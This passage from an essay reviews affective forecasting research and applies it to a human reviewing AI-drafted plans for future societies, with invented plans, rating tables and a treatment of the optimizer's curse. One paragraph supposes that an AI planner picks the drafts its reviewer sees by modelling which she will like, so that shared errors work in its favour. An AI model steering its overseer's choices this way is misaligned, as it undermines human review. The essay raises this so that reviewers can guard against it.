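| Mood after a job rejection | Themselves | 10 minutes | Too gloomy | Immune neglect | Later studies broadly agree, but none repeats the experiment |
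| Happiness after a refusal of tenure | Themselves | Up to 10 years | Too gloomy for the first five | Immune neglect | Only seven people in the key group |
| Liking for a choice they cannot undo | Themselves | Minutes to days | Missed the benefit of finality | Immune neglect | Later experiments support it for small choices |
| Life satisfaction in California | Similar students | Present | Too rosy | Focalism | Error clear, cause less so |
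| Happiness after a football game | Themselves | One to several days | Too extreme | Focalism | Filling in a diary moderates forecasts |
| Mood on dialysis | Themselves as patients | A typical week | Much too gloomy | Failure to foresee adaptation | Little replication |
| Pain of being left out | Another player | During a game | Too mild | Empathy gap | Not found in observers on the same team |
| Effect of longer word lists or a larger chocolate | Themselves and others | Minutes | Too large | Distinction bias | Word-list result failed to replicate |
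| Feelings after an election or exam | Themselves | Days to three weeks | Strength nearly right, frequency and mood too extreme | Misjudging how often they would think about it | Size of the error in dispute |
| A journey spent talking to a stranger | Themselves | One journey | Too gloomy | Underestimating strangers' interest | Londoners enjoyed talking too, but expected to |
| Emotion in a harassing interview | Themselves | Minutes | Anger instead of fear | Possibly an empathy gap | Only 25 women faced the questions |
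| Life satisfaction after German reunification | Themselves | Five years | Too rosy at first | Economic shock, focalism or relative standing | Large survey, cause unsettled |
| Everyday feelings | Themselves | A day or a week | Mostly a little too strong | Unsettled | Earlier studies disagree on the direction |

Most of these errors were overestimates of feeling, but observers underestimated how much exclusion hurts. People mostly predicted their own feelings, and only the predictions about tenure, dialysis and East Germany were for more than a few weeks ahead.

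### Attention and what it leaves out

Many of the errors arise because forecasters focus on things that take up little of the life they are forecasting and leave out what fills it. Someone in Ohio who is asked about California thinks about the winters, while a student in Los Angeles is thinking about her exams. Someone comparing two salaries focuses on the difference between them, which an employee who sees only her own pay doesn't notice. Immune neglect also fits if we count the excuses people make after a rejection as part of the life that forecasters leave out.

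Morewedge, Gilbert and colleagues (2010), in *Consuming experience*, studied a related error. Forecasters overestimate how much comparing an experience with its alternatives will affect their enjoyment of it. The explanation is again attention, because an experience absorbs people and leaves them little attention for what they might have had instead.

Attention does not explain every case. A comfortable reviewer can think hard about hunger and still expect it to be milder than it is, because she can't reproduce the feeling. The Chicago commuters were wrong about how much strangers wanted to talk. Some East Germans may have correctly forecast how they would feel in a thriving economy, but they didn't get one. And some feelings fade even when people still think about what caused them. A reviewer who learned to picture a resident's whole day would still make all of these mistakes.

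### Large, unlikely and nearby events

Buechel, Zhang and Morewedge (2017), in *Impact bias or underestimation?*, offer a theory of when people overestimate their future feelings and when they underestimate them. The theory concerns "outcome specifications", such as an event's size, duration, likelihood and distance. Forecasters give these more weight than people do when the event happens. Forecasters therefore overestimate the effect of events that are large, long, unlikely or near, and underestimate the effect of those that are small, short, expected or distant.

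The proposed mechanism is the one Morewedge and colleagues suggested for comparisons. A real experience evokes more feeling and takes up more attention than an imagined one, so facts such as the odds affect people less.

Buechel, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *More Intense Experiences, Less Intense Forecasts*, tested this with 61 passers-by on a Miami campus, who drew a ball from a bag for a chance to win $1. Some heard that one ball in ten would win and others that nine in ten would, but every ball won. On a 13-point scale, people predicted their happiness would be 9.53 after an unlikely win and 7.27 after a likely one. Winners reported 10.00 and 10.63 respectively. So people greatly underestimated how much they would enjoy the likely win but did not overestimate the unlikely one. In further experiments, the difference between forecasters and experiencers disappeared when the researchers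 diverted forecasters' attention from the odds or drew experiencers' attention to them, which is good evidence for the mechanism.

Ebert and Meyvis (2014) report a similar effect of distance in *Reading Fictional Stories and Winning Delayed Prizes*. A working-paper version, *Psychological distance in hedonic prediction and consumption*, describes an experiment in which 52 students read about a girl who died of meningitis. Forecasters expected the story to affect readers much more if readers believed it was true (6.28 on a nine-point scale) than if they believed it was fiction (3.79). Readers were about equally moved whether they believed it was true (5.79) or fiction (6.18).

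Students who won a small prize were also as happy when they had to wait six weeks for it as when they got it at once, although forecasters expected the wait to make them less happy. But in another experiment, winners did an unrelated task for a few minutes before rating their feelings, and those who had to wait four weeks were less pleased than those who did not. People therefore seem to ignore how far away something is only while they are excited about it, and a reviewer mostly wants to know how residents feel the rest of the time.

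The 2017 experiments varied two facts about each experience at once. People underestimated their pleasure at winning a small prize they expected to win and overestimated it for a large prize they did not expect to win. They underestimated the effect of a short unpleasant video about a distant event and overestimated the effect of a long one about a near event. The errors should be smaller when one fact leads people to underestimate and the other leads them to overestimate, as Buechel, Morewedge and Zhang (2016) predicted in a conference summary also titled *Impact bias or underestimation?*.

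A society planned for the next century is such a mixed case. Since the researchers found that the errors add up, we can write roughly

overestimate = k₁ × size + k₂ × duration + k₃ × improbability − k₄ × distance

where each fact is measured from an ordinary level and each k is the extra weight that forecasters give it. Suppose the society scores 1 on all four. If every k is 1, the reviewer overestimates its effect on people's feelings by 2. If k₄ is 4 and the others are still 1, she underestimates it by 1. The theory therefore doesn't tell her the direction of her error unless she knows the weights, and experiments with $1 prizes and short videos cannot supply them for a new society.

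It is also unclear whether distance and probability would work the same way. In the experiments, the story or prize was equally distant for the forecasters and the people whose feelings they predicted. A society in 2100 is distant for the reviewer but not for anyone living in it. If the distance dulls her forecast, she will underestimate their feelings, but she may avoid this by picturing the day as they will live it. Similarly, the society may seem improbable to her, but it will not surprise people born there.

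The theory has rarely been tested outside the laboratory. The American diary study in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* found small errors in the directions its researchers derived from the theory. But they took the theory to mean that people overestimate their feelings about highly probable events, which is the reverse of the original claim. Under the original theory, the diary events are another mixed case, because they were near but also mild and fairly probable. Small errors are consistent with a mixed case, but an ordinary impact bias would also make people expect too much unpleasantness.

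If the theory is right, the literature may make people seem worse at forecasting their feelings than they are. Christophe and Hansenne (2021) point out in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* that many studies looked at unlikely outcomes, which under the theory are the ones whose emotional effect people exaggerate.

### Forecasts for other people

A reviewer has to predict how strangers will feel. Barkan (2024), in *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting*, begins with a story she heard from a drug company's representative, who said that kidney cancer patients preferred 30 straight days of treatment to three ten-day courses separated by two-month breaks, but their doctors thought it inhumane to give them no break. The representative was promoting the 30-day drug, so this is weak evidence, but a reviewer could easily make the same mistake as the doctors.

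In Barkan's first experiment, 120 Israeli students faced 16 pairs of identical gambles. Before the first gamble in each pair, they planned whether to accept the second if they won the first and if they lost it. Once they knew the result, they could change their minds. Some students decided for themselves, and others guessed what an unnamed student or a close friend would decide. Barkan treats a change of mind as a sign that people had misjudged how the result would affect them.

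When students decided for themselves, their choices differed fairly little from their plans. After a win, 56 percent accepted the second gamble, compared with the 63 percent who had planned to. After a loss, 65 percent accepted, compared with a planned 58 percent. When students guessed what an unnamed student would do, the shifts were in the same directions but were around 20 points. When they guessed for a close friend, the shifts were in the opposite directions.

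Barkan concludes that people generally make smaller errors for themselves than for others. But in her second experiment, with 167 students, decisions for oneself shifted by 13 or 14 points and those for a friend by only 2 or 3. Students with more empathy changed their guesses about a friend more, which is a reason not to assume that empathetic reviewers would forecast better. The experiments measured willingness to gamble, not feelings. No real friend took part, so nobody could check the guesses.

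Barkan also cites earlier work by Igou, who argued that people overestimate how severe and lasting a misfortune will be for others because they know less about how others cope. The error was smaller when they knew the person well. This is a reason to doubt that a reviewer will foresee strangers' recovery more easily than her own.

Information about a person can make a forecast worse, though. Lau, Morewedge and Cikara (2016), in *Overcorrection for Social Categorization Information Drives Impact Bias in Affective Forecasting*, asked 1,042 Democrats and Republicans how people would feel right after their side won or lost the Senate in 2014. Forecasts were significantly more extreme than the feelings real partisans reported when the question named the person's party, but not when it mentioned only "a person". People exaggerated the feelings of members of both their own party and the other party.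 Lau and colleagues found the same pattern when 309 Harvard and Yale fans made forecasts about a football defeat.

The question already told forecasters that the person's side had won or lost, so the label added little useful information. In a later experiment with 1,445 people, forecasts were more accurate when people had to answer quickly. Lau and colleagues take this to mean that people first imagine an ordinary reaction and then adjust it too much because of the label. Forecasters also ranked the person as about average among 100 members of the same group, so they apparently relied on a stereotype of the whole group rather than imagining an unusually fanatical member.

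Stereotypes may also have affected the people in *The Zoom solution* who talked to someone with opposing views. They liked the other person about 1.5 standard deviations more than they had expected, and found the person's arguments more logical and less emotional.

A plan that describes its residents as "former miners" or "believers" might therefore lead a reviewer to expect stronger reactions than those residents will have. She could forecast for "a resident" first and then adjust only for facts that would change that person's day, such as a disability or a low income. Lau and colleagues studied immediate reactions to wins and losses, so it is uncertain whether this approach would help with forecasts about everyday life.

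### From single events to whole societies

None of these studies asked people to judge a society that nobody had lived in. An AI planner may also have chosen its plans for their appeal. Under these conditions, some of the known errors should grow, but others should shrink or reverse.

If a plan changes a whole society, focalism should shrink, because more of what the plan describes will occupy people's days, but errors about relative standing should grow, because everyone's position changes at once. Both claims are inferences.

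The evidence is mixed on whether people predict their feelings less accurately over longer periods. The error in people's predictions of their mood grew in the weeks after the 2016 election, but assistant professors predicted almost correctly how they would feel in the later years after being denied tenure. People may know that they will eventually recover and misjudge only how soon, in which case the error should grow at first and then shrink.

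No forecast in the table reaches beyond ten years, so anything about later decades is inference. People born under the plan will never have lost the old way of life, so if the reviewer pictures the transition, her forecast may be even further off for them than for the first residents.

When nobody has lived through an experience, people should make larger errors of the kind that first-hand reports would have corrected. The only data for this come from the two small experiments with speed dates and personality types. The lack of reports could also lead people to predict the opposite of what they would feel, since they are most likely to mistake pleasant for unpleasant when an experience is new.

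Changes in values could reverse a forecast too. Suppose a plan houses people in large shared households. The reviewer, who values her privacy, would rate an evening there at −4, but someone who grew up in such a household would rate it at +2. If she is halfway between a correct forecast and her own present taste, as the customers who ordered winter coats were, the formula for projection bias gives

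0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1

She foresees that residents will mind the company less than she would, but she still expects them to dislike an evening they would enjoy. She could also make the opposite mistake, expecting them to enjoy something that she likes but they have come to dislike. The figure from the coat orders describes tastes that change with the weather, so applying it to values that change over generations is an inference. Even if she forecast the residents' feelings correctly, she would still have to decide whether a plan should change what people value.

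## Reviewing two AI-planned worlds: a worked example

Several errors can affect the same forecast, so a reviewer who has to approve or reject a plan cannot deal with them one at a time. Two invented plans show how the errors might combine. (All the ratings below are illustrations, not estimates.)

The no-work plan ends paid work. Machines produce nearly everything, and every adult receives an income that is high by today's standards. The short-week plan keeps jobs but cuts the working week to 20 hours, and incomes rise about half as much.

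The reviewer first predicts how much each feature would change an average resident's everyday mood compared with life today, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Feature | No-work plan | Short-week plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher income | +10 | +5 |
| More free time | +6 | +4 |
| Loss of purpose | −12 | 0 |
| Less daily company | −5 | −1 |
| Total | −1 | +8 |

Based on these ratings, she would approve the short-week plan and reject the other. But adding up the ratings assumes the features don't affect one another. That is doubtful, because free time is worth less to someone with nobody to spend it with.

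### Which way each error points

Immune neglect probably makes the −12 for purpose too pessimistic. People who lost their jobs might decide they had never liked the work much, especially if nobody could go back. The evidence for immune neglect supports a milder rating, but it comes mostly from small losses, such as a student job or a photograph, so it isn't enough to determine how much milder.

Correcting for focalism should bring most of the ratings closer to zero. The reviewer has just read about money and work, while residents would often be thinking about dinner or their children. The diary experiments are good evidence that people exaggerate in this way. The income ratings probably need a larger cut than the work ratings, because a full-time job fills about half the waking hours of a working day and most people spend far less time thinking about their bank balance.

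She can learn little about purpose from research on adaptation, because the unemployed people it followed lived among others who had jobs. The research is more useful for income, where the Swedish lottery winners' gain in life satisfaction lasted but was small. At that rate, a prize of about $1.4 million would raise life satisfaction by one point out of 10, equivalent to her +10. The effect on happiness was even smaller.

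An empathy gap would make the −5 for company too mild, because she spends her days among colleagues and may not imagine loneliness well. The experiments on exclusion give this some support, though not for every observer. If she is tired, she may also overrate free time.

Because she read the plans side by side, distinction bias has probably made the 5-point gap between her ratings of the two incomes too wide. Both incomes are well above what people earn now, and residents of the short-week world would seldom think about the larger income in the rejected plan. Having some work differs in kind from having none, so the theory predicts little exaggeration in her ratings of that difference. Replication has confirmed that comparing options spreads their ratings apart, but the evidence is mixed on whether people's actual feelings differ less than those ratings.

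Overestimating how often residents will think about a change is one of the errors with better evidence behind it, at least over days or weeks. It overlaps with focalism, so the reviewer should not lower her ratings twice for the same reason.

She could even be wrong about the direction of the effect, as the Chicago commuters were, if residents are glad to be rid of their jobs. The commuter studies have conflicting results and did not examine work, so they only give her a reason to include the possibility. Finally, if relative standing matters as much as in the illustrative income formula, a rise that everyone receives would be worth a fifth of what she imagines. There is good evidence that relative standing matters, but little on whether people foresee this.

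### A range of verdicts

No study gives a fixed correction factor. The closest, a quarter, comes from the Australian study's forecasts of ordinary days. She can instead recalculate the totals under several assumptions.

| Assumption | No-work plan | Short-week plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First ratings are right | −1 | +8 |
| Every effect is a quarter as large | −0.25 | +2 |
| Income gains are a fifth as large | −9 | +4 |
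| Loss of company hurts twice as much | −6 | +7 |
| Nobody minds the loss of purpose | +11 | +8 |
| Nobody minds it, and income gains are a fifth as large | +3 | +4 |
| Being without a job is a gain of 4 | +15 | +8 |

Cutting every rating by the same proportion doesn't change which plan wins. The no-work plan wins only if the loss of purpose shrinks by more than three-quarters while the income gain stays the same. I doubt the loss would shrink that much without the gain shrinking too, because both changes affect everyone. Losing a job may hurt less when nobody else has one, but a high income may also please less when everybody else has one. A reviewer who reduces the loss for this reason should also reduce the gain, and then the plans nearly tie.

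The short-week plan scores above zero in every row, so approving it is fairly safe if her list of features is complete. Even if the income gains were a fifth as large and the loss of company hurt twice as much, the benefit of free time would have to fall from 4 points to below 1 before the total became negative. The forecast for the no-work plan ranges from −9 to +15, which is a reason to try it on a small scale first, even if a trial could not settle the main uncertainty.

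### Why people dislike described utopias

The reviewer might dislike both worlds even after rating most of their features as improvements. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky reports that he showed descriptions of ideal societies to several hundred people, and that none of the descriptions averaged as high as 4 out of 5.

He thinks such descriptions tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They leave out conflict, which gives people challenges to overcome and much of their humour. They show one way of living, which will suit only some readers. And they lack many things that people value in their present lives but can't name.

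One of Karnofsky's examples resembles the short-week plan. In the novel *Walden Two*, members of a planned community work about four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on music, chess, tennis and the like. Karnofsky finds that almost every sentence of a summary sounds like an improvement for most people, yet he pictures the place with fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain.

In the same survey, single features scored much higher than whole societies. "No one goes hungry", for example, scored at least 4.5, as Karnofsky reports in *Visualizing Utopia*. Forecasting errors could explain part of the difference. Someone who reads that nobody goes hungry can imagine the rest of her life unchanged, while someone who reads about a whole society has to imagine daily life there from a page that doesn't mention colds, jokes or quarrels. But focalism alone should make a list of attractive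 features sound too good, as California did to students in the Midwest. For readers to dislike these societies, they must also be noticing what is missing.

If people fail to foresee how they would adapt, that would help explain why utopias seem alien to them. Karnofsky suspects that much of modern life would horrify someone from 300 years ago, but that a person who lived through the changes one at a time might feel fine about it. But he thinks people are justified in resisting a very different world that they have not reached step by step.

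Readers could also rate the whole below its parts even if they predicted their feelings perfectly. If 90 percent of readers like each of ten features, and liking one is unrelated to liking another, only 35 percent will like all ten (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35). This explanation fits the description that scored best, in which people could do whatever they wanted as long as they did not interfere with anyone else. Each reader could imagine her own life there. But the description also stated that everyone felt happy and fulfilled, which may have raised its score.

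Some people may not want a perfect world. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions how much of various good things they would choose if they could have any amount. On average, people chose about 70 to 80 percent of the maximum for their own lives. More than a third chose perfect health, but fewer than one in ten chose a life of only happiness. Even with a pill for eternal youth, the median person wanted to live to 120.

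Ideals for society were no higher, with national averages between 67 and 78 out of 100. People in China, Hong Kong, India and Japan chose more moderate ideals for themselves than people in the other five places (about 74 compared with 80), so a plan that aimed for maximum happiness might appeal to them even less. These answers may still contain forecasts. Someone might turn down constant happiness because she expects to find it boring, or because she wants to be sad when a friend dies, and only the first reason could be a forecasting error.

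The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment comes closer to separating the two. The machine would give people whatever experiences they liked, so good feelings are guaranteed. Yet 84 percent of participants in a 2014 study by Weijers, and 71 percent in a 2018 study by Hindriks and Douven, preferred reality, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. Unless they didn't believe the guarantee, a wrong forecast of their feelings can't explain why they refused.

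Attachment to the present might explain why people refuse to enter the experience machine. Adam Kolber and Joshua Greene each suggested asking people whether they would leave the machine if they were already in it. As *Reversal test* explains, they expected most people to refuse both to enter and to leave. Later experiments suggest that some of the refusal to enter comes from people's reluctance to leave the life they already have.

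The reviewer can ask herself the same question. If she already lived without paid work, would she vote to bring back the 40-hour week? If she would keep whichever arrangement she had, her objection is mainly to the change. That can be a good objection, since people lose careers and friendships when a society changes, but it applies much more to the first generation than to people born later. If she would vote for the 40-hour week in both cases, she probably objects to life without paid work itself.

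### Picking the best of 100 plans

Suppose the planner drafts 100 plans instead of two, and the reviewer picks the one with the highest forecast. Picking this way favours plans that are good, but also plans she happened to overestimate, so her choice will tend to turn out worse than she forecast, even if her forecasts are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

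Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out a short proof. Write V for a plan's forecast and μ for its true value. Let a be the plan with the highest forecast and b the plan that is really best. Then V(a) is at least V(b), and μ(a) is at most μ(b), so

V(a) − μ(a) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

If the forecasts are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, because the best plan, b, doesn't depend on the reviewer's forecasts. So the left-hand side, how much she overrates her choice, must average zero or more.

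The size of the effect depends on how many plans she chooses from. The table assumes that all the plans are equally good and that her errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of plans | Average overrating of the top plan |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If her errors had a standard deviation of 5 points on the mood scale, she would overrate the best-looking of 100 equal plans by about 12.5 points, which is more than the +8 she gave the short-week plan. This estimate uses half the expected gap between the highest and lowest of 100 draws, which *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives as 5.015 standard deviations.

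The effect is smaller when some plans really are better, because the winner is then more likely to have won on merit. But Smith and Winkler (2007) acknowledged in a correction that it shrinks more slowly than their original article suggested. With three plans whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overrating is 0.54, not the 0.22 first printed. When they are three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07.

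The planner may also have chosen which two worlds the reviewer sees. If it wrote 10,000 drafts and used a model of her judgement to pick the two she would like best, those two will tend to be drafts that benefit from mistakes she and the model share. So she should ask how many drafts the planner discarded and how it chose these two.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each forecast with a prior estimate of how good such plans usually are, and only then to choose. If the true values of plans are normally distributed around an average m with standard deviation τ, and forecast errors have standard deviation σ, the adjusted forecast is

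m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (V − m)

With τ = 4 and σ = 3, the fraction is 16/25, so a plan forecast to be 10 points above average is probably about 6.4 points above it. If all the plans are equally good, τ is 0 and every forecast correctly shrinks to the average.

When all the forecasts are equally uncertain, shrinking them keeps their order and only stops the reviewer from expecting too much of the winner. When some are less certain than others, the order can change, as a reader points out in the discussion of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. If nobody minds the loss of purpose, the no-work plan leads by 11 to 8. But life without work is harder to imagine, so suppose that its forecast has an error of 10 points and the short-week forecast has an error of 5. If plans in general average 0 with a standard deviation of 5, the adjusted forecasts are 2.2 for the no-work plan and 4 for the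 short-week plan, which now wins.

Ben-Haim asks where the prior comes from, a fair question because nobody has tried any of the plans. One answer is to estimate it from the ratings themselves using hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a statistician's note, mentions. If several reviewers rate every plan, their disagreements about the same plan indicate σ, and the spread between plans indicates how much quality varies.

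This method does not correct errors that all the reviewers share. If they rate all 100 plans 5 points too high, the forecasts shrink towards an average that is also 5 points too high. No one could detect this error from the ratings, because it doesn't make the reviewers disagree more. A prior from an independent source would remove part of the error, but in the example with τ = 4 and σ = 3, 64 percent would remain.

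A shared error about one kind of plan is more dangerous, because it also affects the ranking. Suppose every reviewer underestimates loneliness by 5 points, but only in plans that separate people from their friends. Those plans will rank too high, and the more drafts the reviewers compare, the more likely they are to choose one of them. Reports from people who have been isolated might help correct the error, but adding reviewers who have never been isolated would not.

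### Contentment under an unjust plan

The most serious objection to correcting forecasts is that people can get used to deprivation and injustice. Suppose that under the no-work plan a single agency pays everyone's income, and residents have no vote on how it divides the money. The reviewer predicts that they will resent this and takes off 6 points. Then she remembers how often people adapt and expects the resentment to fade. Her corrected forecast may be accurate, but it leads her to put the 6 points back even though the residents still have no vote.

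Jon Elster discusses this problem in *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983. In the fable, a fox decides that some grapes are sour only because he cannot reach them. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. Because the fox's opinion depends on his not being able to have the grapes, it is a poor justification for leaving him without them. But a utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in doing so.

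The women who felt better after a student who asked irrelevant questions rejected them may have done much the same as the fox. A reviewer who corrects for immune neglect will therefore raise her rating of any plan whose residents can talk themselves out of wanting what they have lost.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum were more concerned with people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time. Sen argued that someone who is hungry, ill and without shelter may still be happy after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies" (quoted in Ingrid Robeyns's LibreTexts chapter *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*). Partly in response to such adaptive preferences, Sen and Nussbaum wanted to judge lives by what people are able to do and be (Teschl and Comim, 2005, *Adaptive Preferences and Capabilities*). On their approach, the missing vote counts as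 a loss even if nobody minds.

It is uncertain how common such adaptation is. Robeyns cites David Clark, who found only limited support for it in research on poor countries, and Tania Burchardt, who found that past disadvantage strongly influenced whether British sixteen-year-olds chose to stay in education. The surveys of unemployment and severe disability also suggest that some hardships continue to make people feel worse, and in those cases a correct forecast of their feelings would show the harm.

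A reviewer can also see adaptive preferences where there are none. Serene Khader, another philosopher whom Robeyns discusses, counts a preference as adaptive only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions bad for that flourishing, and would not have arisen in good ones. If someone grows up healthy, educated and well off under the no-work plan and doesn't want a job, her preference probably does not meet these conditions. A reviewer who thinks she is deceiving herself may just be failing to recognise a good life that differs from the reviewer's own. Indifference to voting is more suspicious if schools taught children that voting was pointless.

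Accepting what one cannot have is often sensible. Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few writers would disregard adapted preferences altogether, and Elster opens his chapter with the prayer for serenity to accept what one cannot change. A patient with a permanent colostomy has good reason to accept it, because nobody can reverse it. But the planner could have given residents a vote, so their acceptance of life without one does not excuse its omission.

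The reply to the objection is that felt well-being is only one of several tests of a plan. Leaving the forecast uncorrected would be a poor way to protect people's rights. A reviewer who overestimates how miserable people would be might reject the agency that operates without a vote, but she would also reject harmless communal canteens, and she would approve an unjust plan that people enjoyed from the first day. She does better to make the forecast as accurate as she can and to count the missing vote as a loss whatever the forecast.

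### Keeping separate records

She therefore needs to keep the forecast separate from her other reasons. Otherwise the 6 points are lost in a total, and nobody reading her verdict can tell that she noticed the missing vote. Her notes on the two invented plans might look like this.

| Question | No-work plan | Short-week plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How might average mood change? | −9 to +15 | +2 to +8 |
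| What does the forecast mostly depend on? | Whether people miss work when nobody has any | Whether extra free time stays enjoyable |
| Who might do much worse than average? | People whose only friends were colleagues | People who wanted longer hours and more pay |
| What would people object to before they got used to it? | Having no say over incomes | Probably little |
| What could people no longer do, whether or not they mind? | Earn their own living, go on strike, vote on incomes | Work full time |
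| How hard would it be to go back? | Hard once people have lost their skills | Fairly easy |

The fourth row records the resentment that her corrected forecast leaves out. If residents would object at first and stop only because objecting changed nothing, their later contentment is weak evidence that the rule is fair. The fifth row does not depend on forecasting feelings. Under the no-work plan, residents would lose their vote on incomes. Without jobs, they also could not strike, so they would lose one of the main ways to put pressure on whoever sets those incomes. She might approve the high income and free time but still send the plan back until residents can vote out the people who run the agency.
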